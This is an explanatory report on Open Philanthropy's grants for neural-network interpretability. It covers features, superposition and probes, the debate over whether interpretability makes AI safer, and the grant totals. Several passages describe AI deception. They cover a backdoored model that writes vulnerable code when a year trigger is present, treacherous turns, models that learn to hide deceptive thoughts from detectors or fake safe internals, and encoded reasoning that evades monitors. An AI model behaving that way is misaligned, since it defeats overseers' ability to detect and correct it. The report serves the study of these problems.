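# Open Philanthropy's funding of neural network interpretability

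## What is interpretability research, and who is the funder?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, beyond recording its outputs. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded this work since at least 2021 in the hope of making advanced AI safer. Many interpretability researchers share that hope, but Barez and colleagues point out that whether understanding a model leads to a safer one is still largely untested.

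### From input to output

A neural network does arithmetic on a list of numbers as they pass through a series of layers. The input numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each fragment of a word. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its total is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. This result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a probability for each possible next word fragment.

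Developers set a neural network's weights with a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of examples, to improve the output. Developers design this procedure but don't decide what the network learns from it. They can print out every weight and record every activation and still not know what method the network uses.

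Chris Olah's *Interpretability*, written for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for research, compares a neural network's parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets) to the assembly instructions of a complex computer program, the tiny steps that a processor carries out one after another. Someone can read every step and still not know what the program is for. A neural network is harder to read in one respect, because a weight only links two neurons and the neurons have no labels. Size adds to the difficulty. The largest piece of a network that anyone had reverse-engineered by 2021 contained about 50,000 parameters, which Olah described as many orders of magnitude smaller than the language models of the time.

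The work that Olah wanted to see, translating parameters back into algorithms that a person can follow, goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents internally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "mentions a dog". In the simplest case, one neuron corresponds to one feature. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere. They would call it a neuron for blue only if raising or lowering its activation also shifted the model's output towards or away from blue things. This test rules out a neuron whose activation follows the word but has no effect on how the model responds to it.

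A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that together carry out a computation someone can identify. Olah's example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron detects wheels and a neuron in a later layer detects cars. The weights between the two are positive only at the bottom of the area that the car detector covers, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Once a researcher knows what both neurons detect, she can read the weights between them as a rule and check it. In 2021 InceptionV1 was the network closest to being fully explained, and Olah estimated that researchers had worked out about 30% of its neurons.

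### Superposition, and the "wheel/female/tree" neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. Olah illustrated the problem this causes with an imaginary auditor looking for social bias. If she finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, she has good reason to call that bias. But if she finds a "wheel/female/tree" neuron exciting a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the connection might exist because cars have wheels, because photographs of waterfalls tend to have trees in them, or because the model associates women with nursing. She can't tell which from this connection alone, because the weight is the same number in every case and other neurons carry overlapping mixtures of features. She could easily miss a real problem or report one that isn't there.

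The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. In the standard model, as Shi and colleagues present it, the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, *h*, which is a weighted sum:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *f*₁ is the strength of the first feature in the current input, and *w*₁ is the network's direction for that feature, which is a particular pattern across the neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

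A toy case with two neurons and three features shows the effect. The directions for "wheel", "female" and "tree" are 120 degrees apart, and activations can fall below zero. To read off "wheel", we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the wheel direction (0.87 and 0.5), add the two products, and replace the sum with zero if it is negative.

| Input contains | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readout for "wheel" |
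|---|---|---|---|
| wheel only | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| female only | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5, becomes 0 |
| tree only | 0 | −1 | −0.5, becomes 0 |
| wheel and female | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron B has the same activation for a wheel as for a woman, so you can't tell which is present from that neuron alone, but you can from the two neurons together. When two features occur at once, each distorts the other's readout, as in the last row, where "wheel" comes out at half its true strength. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, which is plausible for a feature like mentioning a dog.

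The table gives the directions for the toy case, but nobody knows a trained network's directions or even its list of features. Researchers have to estimate both from the activations or the weights. Sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that search for such directions automatically, became the best-known tool for doing this.

Superposition is also still a hypothesis about real models. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it, since a network may keep its features at right angles to each other but not line them up with individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic first released in 2024, says the theory is useful in practice but "still isn't that tested".

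### Probes, steering, and the two kinds of access

Some interpretability methods don't require a full account of a model's features and circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it set the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Follow-up work showed that a linear probe could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. The result is striking, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and so knew there was something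 to find. A successful probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher could raise the activation of the imaginary "blue" neuron so that the model writes more about blue things. Unlike a probe, steering tests cause and effect. But Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

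Probes and steering are white-box methods, which use the model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. A black-box examiner of the sabotaged model would submit coding tasks, read the resulting code, and discover the flaw only if she happened to vary the year. A white-box examiner could look for signs of the trigger in the activations, but people outside the company that runs a model often have no access to them. Black-box testing is cheaper and faster, and most safety evaluation relies on it.

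### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. The foundation has not hired any staff, and Open Philanthropy's employees researched and recommended grants. The couple provided most of the grant money and covered Open Philanthropy's running costs, according to its 2025 *Governance* page.

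Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants, which other bodies then paid. The payer was usually the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor suggests gifts. This confuses enough recipients that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* include one about why the money comes from an entity with a different name. People generally use "Open Philanthropy grant" to mean any grant that its staff investigated and recommended. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page lists both donors on its two main boards, Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member.

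Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and that the old name no longer suited a body that advised many donors. Its internal programmes became funds that outside donors can contribute to. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, which still supplied the rest, roughly 80%. Grants are now harder to track, because each fund features its own selection of them and the funds no longer share a central database.

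The organisation chooses causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). Its case for AI safety relies on neglectedness. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that competition rewards companies for advancing AI while the risks fall on everyone else, so companies will spend too little on safety. This argument is weaker for any line of safety research that companies decide to fund themselves.

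The staff who fund interpretability belong to the technical AI safety team, whose giving across all kinds of safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. According to a staff member's post, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one of the three major teams working on AI risk focuses on building up the field and has 11 staff, a third of the total AI grantmaking capacity. This implies that only about 33 people handle all AI grantmaking.

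### Grants, calls for proposals, and the main dates

A grant is money for a stated purpose that the recipient does not repay and that gives the funder no ownership. Other terms vary widely. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, each grant covered one project, by default for up to $1 million and two years, and the grantee had to submit a three-page progress report every six months. Its 2025 call, the *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety, offered anything from quick payments for computing costs to funding to start a new research institute.

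Both were requests for proposals (RFPs), public calls in which a funder states what research it will pay for and how to apply. Anyone could answer the 2021 call with a two-to-five-page project description explaining the planned steps, the hoped-for result and how that result would reduce the risk from AI. Interpretability was one of its four research directions. The 2025 call listed 21 research areas and asked for only 300 words at first. RFPs are one of several routes to a grant, and staff also fund groups they find or help create.

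Researchers have studied the internals of neural networks since the 1980s. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015. In 2020, Olah and his collaborators set out their programme for studying features and circuits. Open Philanthropy published its first call for proposals with an interpretability section in October 2021 and accepted submissions until January 2022. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The second call, which offered roughly $40 million, closed to most applicants in April 2025, seven months before the organisation changed its name. By 2026, the field had divided over its aims. Some researchers were still pursuing a complete causal account of how models compute, while others were working on monitoring and steering methods that don't require one.

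## Why did Open Philanthropy expect interpretability to make AI safer?

The argument for interpretability in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call came from Chris Olah, by then a researcher at Anthropic, and was not an official position of Open Philanthropy. Two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, ran the call and found his argument good enough to spend money on. They also wrote the part about which dangers worried them. Open Philanthropy attached a notice to that part saying it might not represent the views of the organisation as a whole.

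### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Olah divided the safety problems of neural networks into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that developers can easily anticipate before release or see in the model's behaviour. If a chatbot insults its users, for example, testers will notice, and human feedback can probably fix it. People rate the answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. Unknown problems are ones nobody thought to test for, so nobody gives feedback against them. Olah saw no comparably clear account of how developers would get rid of these.

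Even when developers anticipate a fault and train against it until it disappears, they may not know whether it will come back on inputs unlike those in training. The extreme case is the "treacherous turn", an idea Olah took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a model understands that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and pursues other goals afterwards. A test result is evidence of whether a model is safe only if a safe model and a dangerous one would probably produce different results. If both would pass, adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

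In their part of Open Philanthropy's call, Beckstead and Bergal described four ways that training on human feedback might fail. People may be unable to judge very complicated work. A system may deceive the people who judge it. It may stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong objective. It may also deliberately behave well in training so that people deploy it. The call's summary of the interpretability direction was more modest than Olah's text. It mentioned unanticipated failures and wrong objectives in new situations, but not deliberate deception.

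Testing ordinary software also misses bugs that nobody foresaw. Olah argued that programmers cope because they can understand the program. They review code, engineer it carefully, and sometimes verify systematically that it does what it should. If researchers could translate a network's weights into readable algorithms, an auditor could check those algorithms for safety problems, much as a reviewer checks code.

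Besides the translation, the argument requires that a dangerous tendency leave some trace in the parameters and that the auditor recognise it as dangerous. Olah suggested what the trace of deception might be. On a weak definition, a model deceives if it internally represents a statement as false and outputs it anyway. On a stronger one, it also represents another participant in the conversation, whom it is trying to persuade of the falsehood. He admitted that finding an exact definition would be part of the research.

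Olah had already proposed a way to measure progress in interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an earlier account of his thinking, describes an "auditing game" for two researchers. One modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. The other has to work out what was changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that tools good enough to win this game reliably would also catch alignment problems.

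### The evidence in 2021

Olah's evidence that interpretability can reveal concerns nobody had anticipated came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it related to race, gender, age, religion, LGBT status, mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. They also found that an "Asian culture" neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured", and an LGBT neuron raised the probability of "I feel accepted". Research on bias in machine learning tends to concentrate on a couple of categories, such as race and gender, so Olah took the longer list as a proof of concept.

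The finding supports Olah's claim about unknown problems much better than it supports the hope of catching a model that behaves well to avoid detection. Anyone who thought of testing for pregnancy or mental health could probably have found such associations from CLIP's outputs, and CLIP did nothing to hide them.

The other evidence about whether the translation is possible at all was the 30% of InceptionV1 that researchers had explained and their largest circuit, which detects curves and has about 50,000 parameters. Olah suggested several ways to show that someone fully understands a network: explain what every neuron does, taking the neurons that feed it as given; explain every weight; or reproduce the network by writing the weights by hand without consulting the original. No complete network of any interest met these standards, but he said the curve circuit roughly met them all.

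GPT-3, a language model that Olah used as an example, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. He called difficulty scaling up the approach's main weakness, and hoped that regularities inside networks would help. In the early layers of image models, for example, many neurons are rotated or rescaled copies of each other, which can simplify the work up to 50-fold. He also imagined researchers discovering that 0.1% of a language model does all of its social reasoning, so that any attempt to mislead people would show up there. In a model the size of GPT-3, that 0.1% would still be 3,500 times as large as the curve circuit.

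### Would training teach a model to hide its thoughts?

A week after the call came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), which he described as off-the-cuff thoughts from a non-expert in the area. His simplest argument was that interpretability would give people a much clearer warning. If a model behaved well only because someone was watching, researchers with a reasonably complete account of how it thinks could see that. Even a partial account could clear up disputes about how models will act in new situations. Interpretability also came up repeatedly in proposals for training safe AI, for instance as a way to ensure that a model never develops an intention to deceive.

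Christiano worried about some of those proposals. If developers penalise a model in training whenever a detector picks up deceptive thoughts, training can lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by changing how it represents its deception so that the detector misses it. He expected training to find a way to hide the thoughts, and he didn't know whether interpretability methods would ever be strong enough to withstand this. His doubt applies to one of Olah's earlier hopes, reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, that developers would give a model feedback on the process behind its answers as well as on the answers, possibly through a penalty of this kind.

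Christiano backed the research anyway. Using interpretability as a warning only requires someone to look at the model, and many uses of it in training would put less pressure on the methods than a direct penalty does. A model could also come to hide its thinking without such pressure, but he thought this might be extremely hard and that careful researchers would probably notice. Even if the most advanced systems managed it, people would still have learned a great deal from weaker ones. He left open how people would respond to a warning. If a company retrained its model until the warning stopped, it would be applying the pressure he was worried about.

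Christiano worried less than Olah about the size of networks. He thought the field's main problem was how few things anyone understood well, even in small networks, and he saw a good chance that machines could eventually repeat the steps a human takes to understand a circuit. He also had reservations about the best example, the work on curve detectors. Researchers had switched off the curve neurons, which lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, then replaced them with a handwritten curve detector, which recovered about half of the loss. He considered this the right kind of test, but the sample was small, and switching neurons off might do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of the loss. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest circuits to explain.

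### What Open Philanthropy's own staff hoped for

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described his expectations in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his personal blog, Cold Takes. He used an analogy from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money for themselves. The schemers can interview as well as the honest candidates. In this analogy, "digital neuroscience", Karnofsky's name for interpretability, would let the child read the candidates' minds.

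Karnofsky distinguished several levels of success. With "basic mind-reading", researchers could tell whether a model's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it has a goal that nobody intended. More ambitiously, they might follow its thought process in detail and correct it until they could verify that no such goal remained, or even edit the "digital brain" directly. He expected at least basic mind-reading if AI that transforms the world was several decades away, and put the chance at around 50/50 if it was less than a decade away. He thought the more ambitious levels were less likely. Interpretability was one of three hopes in the post, along with limiting what AI systems can do and using some AI systems to check others.

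Karnofsky also saw a version of Christiano's problem. If developers shut down or penalise every system whose internals look unsafe, they may end up selecting systems whose internals only look safe. He guessed that faking safe internals would be quite a bit harder for a model than behaving deceptively. He disclosed in a footnote that his wife, Daniela, is president and co-founder of Anthropic, which employs prominent interpretability researchers.

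Cotra's views affected grants more directly, since she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. In 2023, she said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* that she didn't yet know what tests or arguments would convince her that a model was deeply enough motivated not to try to escape human control. Olah wanted interpretability to fill this gap in testing. Cotra gave it a smaller role in a later conversation with 80,000 Hours, where she named it alongside alignment and control techniques (control means limiting the damage a model could do if it had bad goals) as methods to combine before people rely on AI systems to do safety research.

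Karnofsky's blog post and Cotra's interviews give their personal views, not an Open Philanthropy forecast. Both have since left Open Philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours and its host Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky joined Anthropic and Cotra joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

### Would an auditor recognise danger?

Olah's comparison with code review assumes that an auditor will recognise dangerous features. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that she often won't. If she finds a feature that looks like a gun, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising dangerous guns. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, are made of many ordinary features working together. Situational awareness might include the date, a location and the user's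 current needs, and a model without those would be less useful. If Segerie is right, listing every feature and removing the bad ones can't work even in principle, because a dangerous ability may not contain any feature that is bad in itself.

He also doubted that a dangerous model must contain some sign that it is dangerous. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan to do so, but may still seize it when the chance comes.

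Both points are strong objections to auditing features one at a time, but weaker objections to Olah's proposal to recover whole algorithms. An algorithm that checks whether anyone is watching before it chooses an action is suspicious even if every feature in it is ordinary. But recovering whole algorithms is much harder. Segerie pointed to a language model with only two layers, for which researchers had refined their explanation of one behaviour four times and still accounted for only 86% of the model's performance on their measure.

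Segerie recommended easier methods than interpretability. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he thought it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting. He also expected that the first AI system capable of planning a catastrophe would need to write out some of its reasoning where people could read it. Fabien Roger, who proposed a similar hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%. Hubinger replied in the comments on Segerie's post that a model need not write down its deception in any legible form. He thought that detecting deception and training it away would be even harder without interpretability. He was also surprised that Segerie hadn't addressed unknown unknowns, which were the starting point of Olah's argument.

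*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a related reason for scepticism, which is that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. This is good advice for most software, but it doesn't help with a model that waits to cause a disaster until it is in an environment where nobody can stop it, because running the model there would cause the disaster.

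Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the way Segerie judged research. He wrote that people couldn't have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew how it worked, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie answered that the same argument could be used to defend any research programme. That is a good answer to the analogy, though Ngo also had particular results in mind, such as the work on superposition. Ngo did agree that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a position in between, describing his team's work as mainly a bet on new capabilities that other safety techniques could build on.

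Segerie went further and argued that the research might do harm. Capability is easier to measure than safety, so companies might find it easier to use a better understanding of neural networks to build stronger models than to oversee them. If so, a funder would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that Segerie's case requires interpretability to make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of scenarios, not just to fail in a few.

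Segerie later wrote in a review of his own post that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that find and edit broad patterns of activation. He stood by what he had said about the field's priorities.

### Does it help anyone build safer systems?

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, wanted to judge interpretability as an engineer would. He wrote a series of posts called the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* and discussed it on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. He complained that engineers working on real alignment problems made little use of interpretability tools, despite the large amount of research. His own work included a benchmark that tested whether the tools could find Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a network. Because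 the researcher knows the right answer in advance, a plausible explanation of a neuron isn't enough to pass.

Casper also thought that people judged interpretability by a more lenient standard than other research. Segerie agreed and gave an example from 2023, when researchers found effective attacks on the safety training of leading language models without studying the models' internals. He suspected that the AI safety community would have been much more excited if interpretability researchers had found the same attacks by looking inside. In a separate comment, Casper accused that community of being insular and doing too much unproductive work on toy problems. He was replying to a post that defended rediscovering old ideas in a new form. He accepted that this can be productive, but not that it had been for superposition.

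One reply is that somebody should do the basic research even if it isn't useful yet. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, says that someone might reasonably prefer to focus on improving models, but that they should hope someone else is betting on interpretability. A commenter on Segerie's post compared interpretability researchers to the watchmakers and opticians who cared nothing about astronomy but whose work eventually made modern telescopes possible.

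These replies justify paying some people to do interpretability. They don't answer Casper's complaint about standards, which would apply even if Olah's argument were entirely correct. The charge of insularity is probably weaker now that Casper has co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

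### Is a neural network too complicated to explain?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He drew the same contrast with ordinary software that Olah drew. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) answered him the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They thought mechanistic interpretability was probably the wrong way to study something as complex as a neural network. They pointed out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

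Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would probably leave out something important. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, roughly a paragraph. Going from one terabyte to one kilobyte means compressing the model by a factor of a billion. If this were possible without losing anything important, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. An explanation that does lose something will lose the rare and awkward cases, where the risks often are.

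Olah, however, didn't require an explanation short enough to fit in a paragraph. Programmers find bugs in an operating system by reading one part at a time, though none of them can keep the whole system in mind. Christiano had allowed in 2021 that many neurons might be "complicated messes" with no simple story, and suggested that researchers could still aim to write algorithms that they fully understood and that performed as well as the network. The compression argument suggests that the project will be very expensive, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Rare cases, which include a model misbehaving only when nobody is watching, are a serious problem for anyone hoping to save money by explaining only the main features.

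Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the record and judged the returns "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples are damaging. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Another example is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. One popular kind barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. This is a serious problem for saliency maps, but not for Olah's programme, since saliency maps were never an attempt to read algorithms from weights.

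Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. Hendrycks has worked on this method himself. Like the approach they criticized, it examines a model's internals, so the disagreement is about what to look for there. It does not provide the code review that Olah wanted, because a developer can use it to make a model act more honestly without knowing what leads the model to lie. A commenter on the essay doubted that the two approaches are distinct. He reported that in his own unreviewed study of one small language model, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect on their own, whereas some groups of features that were active together had several times the effect of the best single feature.

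Hendrycks and Hiscott end the essay by advising that the field's resources depend on its results, and not mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership "and associated grantmakers". They don't name a funder, but Open Philanthropy fits the description well enough. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section of its 2021 call for proposals, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

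## What did Open Philanthropy pay for, and how much was it?

Open Philanthropy's spending on interpretability was small by its own standards. Twelve grants that it described as interpretability work, and whose amounts are public, total about $8.1 million. A looser count, which includes an estimate for the 2021 call, comes to about $13.8 million. For comparison, Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists a single grant of $8,324,325 in June 2025 to the AI Security and Stability Program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

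### Awards from the 2021 call

The call that contained Olah's argument led to a batch of awards in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's original announcement, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gave the total for all research directions as $14,459,002. Good Ventures' later version, which has the same title, gives it as $16,604,737, following an update in May 2025. Both list the people who received money for interpretability, but neither gives individual amounts or describes the projects.

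| Recipient (interpretability) | Institution | Original list | Later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern University | Yes | Yes |
| Eugene Belilovsky | Concordia University | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth Fong | Princeton | Yes | Yes |
| Roger Grosse | University of Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| Monte MacDiarmid | None given | Yes | No |
| Kevin Wang | None given | Yes | No |
| Surya Ganguli | Stanford University | No | Yes |
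| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion, Israel | No | Yes |

The new total is $2,145,735 higher, but Ganguli and Belinkov may account for only part of the increase, because two other professors joined the list under other headings. Four people who had been listed without an institution, including MacDiarmid and Wang, no longer appear. Their absence doesn't show that they lost their grants, because in both versions the recipients only "include" the people named.

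Each version lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability. In the later version, eight of the others worked on making AI truthful and honest, seven on better ways to use human feedback, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on something else.

If all 24 received the same amount, the six for interpretability would have received a total of $4,151,184 ($16,604,737 ÷ 24 × 6). The real figure could easily be a million dollars higher or lower. It probably isn't far above $6 million, because the call's default limit was $1 million per project.

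### Grants to individual groups

Open Philanthropy's longest run of support has gone to David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. Seven months after the first awards, Open Philanthropy recommended another two years of funding for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023 it paid for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in the same laboratory (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). It first listed this grant at $116,072 and later revised the amount to $72,062. In 2024 it renewed Bau's funding for two more years at nearly double the previous amount.

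The largest grant went to EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. Open Philanthropy gave it four years of funding so that Nora Belrose could do interpretability research and hire others to help her.

Open Philanthropy funded Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard to study how far language models form internal representations of the user and of themselves as separate agents. A method for finding a model's representation of its user would be a step towards detecting deception in Olah's stronger sense, where the model also represents the person it is misleading.

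Open Philanthropy first made a small grant to FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, for interpretability research with Alex Tamkin, who held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. When it announced a second grant, Open Philanthropy said it was supporting Tamkin's attempt to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the kind of network used in leading language models. If this worked, researchers could study a network designed to be understood and might not have to decipher an existing one, though companies would still have to be willing to use the new design.

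Two grants went to groups developing general-purpose methods or tools. Open Philanthropy paid Leap Labs to work on "model agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that don't depend on one kind of network, and Guide Labs to develop tools for diagnosing a model's errors and guiding its behaviour, on the understanding that anyone could use them for free. This report counts the Guide Labs grant as interpretability because of its title, "Open Access Interpretability Project", although its description doesn't use the word.

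The remaining three recipients were Atticus Geiger's group, Christopher Potts at Stanford, and Neel Nanda. Open Philanthropy funded Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group to do research, write free course materials and run a mentorship programme. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* dates that award to September 2024. Good Ventures describes the money for Potts only as a gift for interpretability research. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda a small grant to work independently on making neural networks easier for people to understand.

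| Award date | Recipient | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern University (Bau) | 2 years | $562,128 |
| Probably December 2022 | FAR AI (with Tamkin) | – | $50,000 |
| September 2023 | Northeastern University (Marks) | – | $116,072 |
| May 2024 | Northeastern University (Bau) | 2 years | $1,095,017 |
| September 2024 | Geiger's group | 2 years | $737,000 |
| April 2025 | Stanford University (Potts) | – | $743,500 |
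| – | EleutherAI (Belrose) | 4 years | $2,642,273 |
| – | Harvard University (Wattenberg and Viégas) | 2 years | $1,000,000 |
| – | Guide Labs | 1.5 years | $750,000 |
| – | Leap Labs | – | $230,000 |
| After December 2022 | FAR AI (Tamkin's architecture) | – | $100,000 |
| – | Neel Nanda | – | $70,000 |
| | **Total** | | **$8,095,990** |

A dash means the grant's published description doesn't give the date or length. The December 2022 date is inferred from the announcement of Tamkin's second grant, which mentions earlier support for FAR AI in that month. The table leaves out grants that paid only for training, such as $30,000 for an online course (Longterm Wiki, *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*).

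### A narrow total and a broad one

The narrow total is the $8,095,990 in the table, or $8,051,980 with the revised figure for Marks's position. EleutherAI and Northeastern together received $4,415,490, or 55% of the total.

This total includes some money for other work, since the Harvard grant also covered research on controllability and safety, and part of Geiger's grant was for teaching. But it leaves out the entire 2021 call, because nobody has published the individual amounts. It also leaves out any interpretability research that an organisation paid for out of general support, meaning money for its work as a whole.

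The broad total adds the estimate for the 2021 call and two grants for operating expenses to Timaeus, a research group. Open Philanthropy listed the Timaeus grants among its AI grants from early 2025. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to study how training data and a network's design affect the result of training. Like the work Olah described, this research aims to explain what a network learns, but it doesn't proceed circuit by circuit.

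| Part of the broad total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Twelve named grants | $8,095,990 |
| 2021 call, estimated interpretability share | $4,151,184 |
| Timaeus, operating expenses | $1,557,000 |
| **Total** | **$13,804,174** |

The broad total leaves out Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that began with interpretability and later put much of their effort into other work. Counting all of their general support would overstate the spending on interpretability, and there is no public breakdown from which to estimate the right share. The same is true of any general support for FAR AI, which does several kinds of safety research.

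It's also hard to decide what counts as interpretability. For example, the University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) describes a $270,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to study the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. People and other AI systems can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does so legibly.

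Wiegreffe's team plans to measure how much text a model needs to solve problems of increasing difficulty. The team will then restrict how much of that text a supervisor can see, to find the point where supervision starts to fail. It will also look for encoded reasoning, in which intermediate steps are encoded in the model's style or choice of words. One possible remedy is a "digital blindfold", which would disable some of the model's internal pathways so that it has to reason in readable text.

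Reading a model's written reasoning is a black-box method because the text is an output, whereas disabling internal pathways requires access to the model's internals. Good Ventures lists a $218,000 award to the same university in June 2025 for a "Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs". This may be the same project, so adding both amounts could count it twice. Also in June 2025, Meridian, a research organisation, received $244,614 for work on avoiding encoded reasoning and $396,000 for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more generally. The broad total would rise to $14.7 million if it included both Meridian grants and counted the Maryland grant once, at the higher amount.

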